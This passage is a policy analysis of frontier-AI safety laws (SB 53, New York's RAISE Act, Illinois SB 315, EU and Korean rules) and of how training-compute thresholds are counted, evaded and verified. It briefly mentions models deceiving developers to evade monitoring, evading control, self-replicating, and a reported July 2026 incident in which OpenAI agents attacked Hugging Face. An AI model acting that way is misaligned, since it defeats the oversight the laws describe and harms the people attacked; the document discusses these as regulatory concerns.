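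The order defined red teaming broadly, covering discriminatory outputs and unexpected behaviour as well as misuse, but the reporting duty was narrower. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write red-teaming guidelines, and developers would then report how their models performed in tests based on them. Until then, developers had to report red teaming on only four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. This interim list omitted chemical and nuclear weapons, although the order's definition of a dangerous model included them.

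Before NIST's guidelines, red teaming itself was voluntary, and companies that did it chose how long to test and whether to involve outsiders. A company that found its model could help a terrorist make a pathogen had to report the finding and anything it had done in response, but the reporting provisions gave no official the power to stop the model's release.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The review under his own order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may also ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the government gets access to the model before other trusted partners do. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review could miss dangers if the criteria are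 too narrow or the time is too short. It also notes that companies taking part may face closer questioning about their red-teaming results, which gives a company with bad results a reason not to take part.

### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

California came close to imposing a real testing duty in 2024 with SB 1047 (text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act*, 2024). The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol with a testing procedure before training a model above the bill's compute and cost thresholds. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. Developers would also have needed a way to shut the model down promptly.

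Before releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

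Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. According to *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, his concern was that the bill was too broadly written and not appropriately risk-based.

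Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 missed dangerous small models is weaker than it sounds, because the bill used size only to decide which models it covered and made the decision about release depend on the risk. The objection also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 has the same 10^26 FLOP threshold but doesn't include SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law.

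### Who comes under SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines two classes of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

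A model counts as a foundation model only if it is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. This leaves out most specialised biological models, which the executive order had covered.

Nearly all of SB 53's safety testing provisions apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" when it releases a model, but it can do so without running any tests, because the report only has to give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. The developer must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties clause mentions only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that published nothing would apparently break the law without owing a fine.

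The revenue test makes sense as a way to spare companies that can't afford a compliance department, but it is less useful for identifying dangerous models. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise long before its revenue reaches $500 million a year. Such a company could train one of the most capable models in the world, and California would require little more from it than a description of the product.

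Unlike the EU AI Act, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell the authorities that a model has crossed the threshold. The transparency report doesn't have to state the model's training compute either, so the public has to rely on the developer to recognise that the law applies.

### What a large developer must assess and publish

The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

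- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the list of risks in the EU's Code of Practice. It leaves out the manipulation of large populations. Read literally, it also leaves out an attack on a hospital network in which a criminal uses a model but directs each step, because a human is then overseeing the model's conduct. The Code would count that attack as cyber offence. The definition also excludes information that is already public in a similar form, so a developer can argue that a model that repeats a virology textbook adds no catastrophic risk.

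A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, about half of them directly related to testing. The developer must describe how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, how it chooses safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors and how it handles risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The remaining subjects include security, incident response and internal governance.

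The developer then has a series of deadlines:

- **By the release of a new or substantially modified model:** the transparency report, with summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the part that outside evaluators played, and anything else the developer did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report.
- **Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses:** a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, sent confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
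- **Within 30 days of a material change to the framework:** the new version and a justification.
- **Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident:** a report to the Office of Emergency Services. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must explain the redactions where they can and keep the full version for five years. Redaction is sensible for a test of whether a model can design a pathogen, but it also means that the public will see less of the most important tests than of the others.

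The incident rule covers fewer events than its name suggests. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the company, seems like the kind of event a state would want to hear about within 15 days, but it may not qualify. Nobody reported an injury, so it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that met these conditions.

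### Does SB 53 require any particular test?

SB 53 doesn't specify which tests to run, how long testing must last, or what result would prevent release, and it doesn't require developers to bring out a model's full abilities. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) likewise finds that the state's laws as a whole set no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

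The law implies that a large developer will do some testing. The developer's framework has to describe how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and a framework that said it does no assessment would probably not comply. But either a question set that takes an afternoon or an eight-week trial with novices could satisfy the law, if the framework promised no more.

Suppose the imaginary company, whose second model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, had revenues of $600 million last year. In its framework, the company promises to give each new model a hundred hacking exercises and, if the model solves more than fifty, to delay release until outsiders have tested the safeguards. The second model solves sixty, and the company releases it on schedule. This breaks the framework, so the company owes a penalty of up to $1 million.

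If the company had promised in its framework only to "consider evaluation results alongside other relevant factors", it could run the same exercises, get the same result of sixty and release the same model. It would still have complied, as long as somebody considered the results.

The company with the strict framework may also be able to avoid being bound by it. It can change the framework first, release the model under the new rule, and publish the change and its reasons up to 30 days later. Nothing in the law's text clearly prevents this. Having to publish the reasons is some deterrent, but customers might have been using the model for a month before anyone outside the company learned that the rule had changed.

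The law provides some ways to catch a developer that doesn't do what it says. A large developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can give the Attorney General evidence of a violation, or of a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and the company may not retaliate. These protections matter more here than under a law with fixed tests, because the staff may be the only people who know what the company did.

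Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum for the same company would be at least fifteen times as much. Penalties for several violations could add up, and a public finding of dishonesty might cost a developer more than the fine. Still, the penalty alone would not deter a company that expects a month's head start on its competitors to bring in tens of millions of dollars.

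California's SB 53 provides for regular reviews of the threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must favour definitions that companies can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The legislature would have to amend SB 53 to adopt a recommendation, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation.

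### New York's additions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original covered only models that both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version adopts California's definition.

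Most of the new text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches SB 53 almost word for word, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it doesn't require any particular safety test, but a few changes could make it stricter in practice.

New York's law requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. This may be only a difference in drafting, but if a court gives it weight, the imaginary company's promise to consider "other relevant factors" would be harder to defend in New York than in California. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty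 in New York is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The largest difference is that New York creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can write regulations, and it may consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the Act lists, without new legislation. For instance, it could ask them to submit their frameworks or share information after an incident. But the extra powers that the Act spells out concern reporting and publication, so it is doubtful that the office could order a developer to run a biology trial.

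Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, plus any further information the office asks for. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so New Yorkers will at least know which developers consider themselves covered.

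### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two states' laws. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but large developers don't need a framework until 1 January 2028.

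The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a later starting date for developers' frameworks but not for transparency reports, which must summarise the assessments made under those frameworks. A large developer that releases a model in 2027 would thus have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though in practice it will already have one for California.

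From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York has a comparable duty. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that they don't require developers to hire one. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. If the company promised an easy test in its framework and ran it, it should pass the audit, even if a better test would have shown the model to be dangerous.

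An audit would catch a company that set a limit of fifty exercises and ignored the result, but it would do little about a vague promise to consider all relevant factors. The requirement is still an improvement on leaving the Attorney General to depend on whistleblowers and published summaries. Illinois also requires the summaries of risk assessments to be machine-readable, which should make developers' claims easier to compare.

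The table sets out the three laws together.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Foundation models above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue test for the main duties | Above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
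| What the framework must address | Catastrophic risk, using capability thresholds that the developer sets | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
| Due by release | Transparency report with summaries of risk assessments and results | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Internal use | Summary of any risk assessment every three months, or on a reasonable schedule set by the developer | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Same as New York |
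| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Does it require a particular test? | No | No | No |

These three laws are so similar that a developer can write one framework for all of them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common ground. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. The laws also share a weakness, because if a developer's framework is vague, no other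 state imposes a stricter testing standard. California may be the first to diverge, since its November 2026 recommendations include safety and security standards (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European approach. For AI systems whose training compute exceeds a level set by decree (10^26 FLOP in the government's 2025 draft), the Act itself requires the operator to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The operator must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

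A Korean operator therefore has a statutory duty to assess risk, regardless of its own policy. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular dangerous-capability evaluation, and the ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year, so breaching the duty had limited consequences, at least for 2026.

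## How is training compute counted, and what escapes the count?

The EU, the American states and South Korea all rely on developers to work out their own training compute. Developers estimate it from the model's design or from how long their chips were in use. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

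### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to compute how each parameter should change.

The second method uses the hardware:

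training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

Some companies publish chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. In practice, chips run well below their peak speed, partly because they spend time waiting for data.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 that December. Both models are old, but their developers published the figures needed to apply the two methods.

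| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimate from the design | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Reported chip-hours | 30.8 million | 2.7 million |
| Estimate from the chips, at 40% of peak speed | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

The hardware estimates use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100. Meta trained on that chip and reported reaching 38% to 43% of its peak. DeepSeek used the H800, a version for the Chinese market with about the same peak. DeepSeek's two figures would match exactly if its chips reached about 35% of peak, which is plausible. Its numbers are therefore consistent with each other, though all of them come from DeepSeek.

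The hardware method is sensitive to its assumptions. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in a less precise number format, for which Nvidia rates the chip at twice the speed. Using that rating and assuming the chips ran at 50% of peak, as the Commission does in its worked examples, gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold.

Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is almost four times the EU threshold, so the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and Meta would have to evaluate it and carry out the other duties in Article 55. Because the model was on the market before August 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply. The model's training compute is less than half the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws.

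DeepSeek-V3 used a third of the EU threshold, so the presumption doesn't apply to it, although the Commission could still designate it. It exceeds 10^23 FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose. That classification brings duties on documentation and copyright, some of which the Act waives for openly licensed models, but no duty to test for systemic risk. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the draft set this lower threshold at 10^22 FLOP.

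DeepSeek-V3 also shows how a small ambiguity can move a model across a threshold. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. The Commission gives the first formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters every time, and defines the parameters as the total number. Applying that definition to DeepSeek-V3 would wrongly give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU threshold, because the unused parameters do no arithmetic. DeepSeek's chips could not have done that much work in the hours they ran, even at full speed.

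### What counts in the EU

The EU threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute. Under the Act's recitals, this includes compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces). Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table applies the guidelines to a smaller model from the imaginary company.

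| Activity | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, of which the company keeps a tenth | 2.5 × 10^24 | Yes, including the discarded data |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training the larger model that generated the data | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | 2 × 10^24 | No |
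| Evaluations and red teaming | 5 × 10^23 | No |

The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company has to notify the Commission. If the company could leave out the discarded data, the total would be 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the presumption would not apply.

The guidelines also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a provider may be unable to tell such data from other public text. This makes sense for data that strangers have posted online, but read literally, the exclusion would also let the company publish its own synthetic data and bring its total down to 8 × 10^24.

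Counting the compute used to generate training data matters because generating the data can take far more compute than training on it. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and used about 540 times as much compute to generate each move as to train on it. Reinforcement learning for language models works similarly, since the model has to generate many attempts before it can learn from them.

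Providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. They should make the estimate before the main training run begins and, if it is below the threshold, keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

### What counts in California

Under SB 53's shorter rule, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A developer therefore can't stay below 10^26 by dividing training into stages.

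The California rule doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 for generating synthetic data and 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. If the synthetic data counts as part of training, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model. If it doesn't, the total is 9 × 10^25 and none of SB 53's duties apply to the model. Both readings are defensible, and the company initially decides which to use.

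### When another company modifies the model

In the EU, everything a provider does to its own model after the main pre-training run starts counts as part of the same model's development, so the compute keeps adding up. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a different company that modifies the model normally becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

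A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model, which is more than the EU threshold for an entire model, without normally becoming a provider. If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta has published its figures, so a modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't make the company a provider, though it would if Meta had kept them secret.

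The Commission made the limit relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. But fine-tuning can change what a model can do with far less than a third of the original compute. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. *Beyond Training* notes that fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards. A company that did this with little compute would probably have no testing duty under the one-third rule. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

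### Four gaps and their remedies

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could make a model more capable than its counted compute suggests. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote it while Executive Order 14110 was in force and before the Commission published its guidelines, and lawmakers have since narrowed some of the gaps.

The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to train a model to just below it and then improve the model with fine-tuning that the law doesn't count. The executive order didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted, and SB 1047 would apparently have counted it only for models already above 10^26 operations.

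Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it adds up to more than 15% of the original compute. They derive this figure from published scaling data in which a model's loss varied by about 1% by chance, so only a fall of about 2% would reliably show improvement. Under the scaling law they use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. A 2% fall therefore takes 14.4% more compute, since (1/0.98)^(1/0.15) = 1.144.

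The 15% limit mainly helps by sparing small developers. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024. Fine-tuning that used 15% of the 10^26 threshold would cost about $15 million by the paper's estimate. But because the limit depends on average prediction error, it would miss a small amount of fine-tuning that made a model much better at one dangerous task. The EU and California now count a developer's own fine-tuning without any such minimum, which largely closes this gap for the original developer.

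Reusing an existing model is harder to deal with. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Two related techniques use trained agents to speed up the reinforcement learning of new ones. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to a factor of ten. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student that falls below the threshold.

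One remedy would cover every student model whose teacher model exceeded the threshold. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. Pistillo and Villalobos thought the lower threshold manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24. But small teams can afford distillation, so that number could grow quickly.

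A factor of ten also seems too large for a general rule. In some of the paper's examples, the student was a smaller model, but that doesn't mean it took proportionally less compute to train. In the experiment the paper plots, the best distilled models saved 60%, a factor of 2.5. The Commission chose not to count the teacher's training, so this gap remains in the EU. California's rule doesn't mention teachers, but a company that trained one above 10^26 would still be a frontier developer.

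In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it. The enlarged model learns faster than one trained from scratch. In the experiments Pistillo and Villalobos report, this saved 20% to 76% of the training compute, so they would lower the threshold for expanded models to about half its normal level, or to a fifth as a precaution. Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, such as BERT and GPT-2, so the savings might not carry over to the largest models.

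The Commission's guidelines now require providers to count the compute behind any existing parameters they build on, and California's reference to "other material modifications" probably has the same effect. A developer can't avoid the threshold by counting each stage separately. Neither rule adjusts for the compute that expansion saves, and there is a good reason not to. Under the proposed remedies, two models trained with the same number of operations could face different thresholds. The regulator would have to find out which techniques each developer used and estimate how much they helped, so the count would no longer be the simple arithmetic that made training compute attractive.

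The last gap is inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model can give better answers if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and picks the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference can make up for roughly 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and programming, larger increases in inference bring further gains.

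They propose converting the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 operations to answer a request. If the developer let it use 10^14, the regulator would treat the model as though its training had taken 10^26. (The paper's own example has 10^15, but that doesn't match the thousandfold increase it describes.)

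This remedy would be the hardest to apply. The amount of inference can vary between requests, so the same model could be above the threshold for one user and below it for another. Regulators would also have to watch hundreds of models trained with as little as 10^23 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that cost may limit the problem, since extra inference makes each request more expensive. That is reasonable for a chatbot with millions of users, but a criminal looking for a single software flaw might pay a thousand times the usual price.

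The EU threshold excludes inference after release, but under the Commission's guidelines providers count the inference they use to generate private training data. *Beyond Training* considers having cloud companies monitor inference, as others have proposed for training. It warns that these companies would have to handle a huge number of small, automated requests instead of a few long jobs, and that checking individual requests would intrude on users' privacy.

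### Who can check the figure?

A provider notifying the Commission should give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. The developer's records are the best evidence, because they show how many chips it used, for how long and how efficiently. Erben and colleagues would have required providers to include these details and the model's basic architecture in the notification. They also wanted providers to report both estimates, so that officials could look for discrepancies.

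Comparing the estimates would expose only large errors. Erben and colleagues examined 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so the comparison might not distinguish an honest developer from one that hid a quarter of its compute. Officials could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, but a developer with better training methods would look as suspicious as one that lied.

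Cloud companies hold the most useful independent records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates their billing data as usable now, because it already shows what type of chips a customer rented and for how many chip-hours. Researchers have also trained software to recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their work. No single cloud company has a complete record of a training run if the developer spreads it over several companies or uses its own data centres. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission obtain cloud companies' data.

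Electricity meters provide a rougher check. They can show that a data centre is running heavy workloads, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. The chips would be a better source. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and they aren't secure against tampering. Chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure counters, which would take another four years to become widespread.

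Finding an undeclared training run is harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider how inspectors could find hidden computing capacity under an international agreement. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU threshold in about a month and the American one in under ten months. A developer could therefore cross either threshold in a data centre that satellites might miss.

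Sales records and other public information reveal more about who owns the chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centres for only about 15% of the total. A regulator that knows a company has enough chips to cross a threshold has a reason to ask questions. It would still need the company's records or an employee willing to talk to learn how the chips were used, which is why Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.

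## Do compute thresholds still pick out the most capable models, and what could do better?

Counting training compute accurately is useful only if the models with the highest counts are the ones worth testing. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so the thresholds lawmakers had chosen would probably fail to reduce risk. Much more evidence has appeared since, some of it from AI developers.

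### Hooker's argument and the reply

Hooker pointed out that small models keep overtaking much larger ones. In her example, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the previous year's Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The difference in compute is smaller because Meta trained its model on far more text. Training compute, estimated as six times the parameters times the training tokens, was about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3 8B and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B. Getting a better result with about a fifth of the compute within a year is a large change for a law that sets a fixed compute threshold.

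She also argued that nobody can predict at what scale a dangerous ability will appear, so there was little scientific basis for choosing 10^25 or 10^26. She still recommended a compute threshold, but one that moves as the field changes and is combined with other indicators of risk.

Heim and Koessler reply that a first filter need not be exact, because the tests that follow will supply better evidence. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, those tests will show that it is harmless, and the developer will have lost some time and money. But if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to test it, and no later step corrects the mistake. A crude first filter is therefore acceptable only if it errs towards covering too many models. The evidence since 2024 suggests that the 10^26 threshold covers too few.

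### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP of training to take over a company's network, and better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of r every year. After t years, the same capability takes 10^26 / r^t FLOP. This falls to 10^25 FLOP when r^t = 10, which is after log 10 / log r years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough |
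|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3 years 11 months |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2 years 1 month |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1 year 5 months |
| Sixfold | 2.8 × 10^24 | Under 16 months |

The 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold rows are the two ends of the range of estimates that Epoch AI cites.

Recent progress may be faster than these estimates suggest. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR then investigated Anthropic and concluded that capabilities there were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in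 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's view that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors.)

METR measured capabilities, which also improve when developers use more compute, so its result doesn't directly give a rate of efficiency gains. But a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, said that gains in compute efficiency seem to be a very large part of the acceleration. If efficiency used to triple every year and that pace has doubled, it now triples every six months, or grows ninefold a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability would then fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in under 13 months.

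The newest models can stay above a fixed threshold even as better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The leading companies benefit from these methods too, and can use the compute they save to build something stronger. If they also keep increasing their compute, the strongest models stay above the threshold, and the models below it can only do what the leaders' models could do a year or two earlier. The models below the threshold could still be dangerous, but it would keep picking out the most capable ones.

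### When the largest model is not the strongest

Leading companies have not always used more training compute for each new model. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier generation of GPT models was about a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend.

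One reason is that OpenAI did not have enough chips to spare. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that the company had about 500,000 at the beginning of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve its customers and run experiments. The other reason is that researchers had found cheaper ways to improve a model than making it larger. Josh You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

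Both reasons could be temporary. Companies are building more data centres, and Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5. Still, GPT-5's smaller total shows that a developer's best model can use less compute than the model it replaces, even at one of the richest developers in the industry. That smaller total does not by itself mean GPT-5 is below 10^26.

Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 help explain how this happens. OpenAI released its models' pre-training loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and proposed it as a shared measure for the industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief scientist, replied on 4 December by publishing each model's loss alongside its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives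 his numbers for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same pre-training loss, which measures error in predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. Most of this improvement came from reinforcement learning, which hardly changes pre-training loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 12 points below o3, so a limit based on loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 first. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

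The case for compute thresholds assumes that more compute lowers loss and that lower loss brings greater capability. Between 2023 and late 2025, loss was a poor indicator of which OpenAI model was the most capable, which weakens that reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. Loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3, which suggests that pre-training is once more a larger source of progress.

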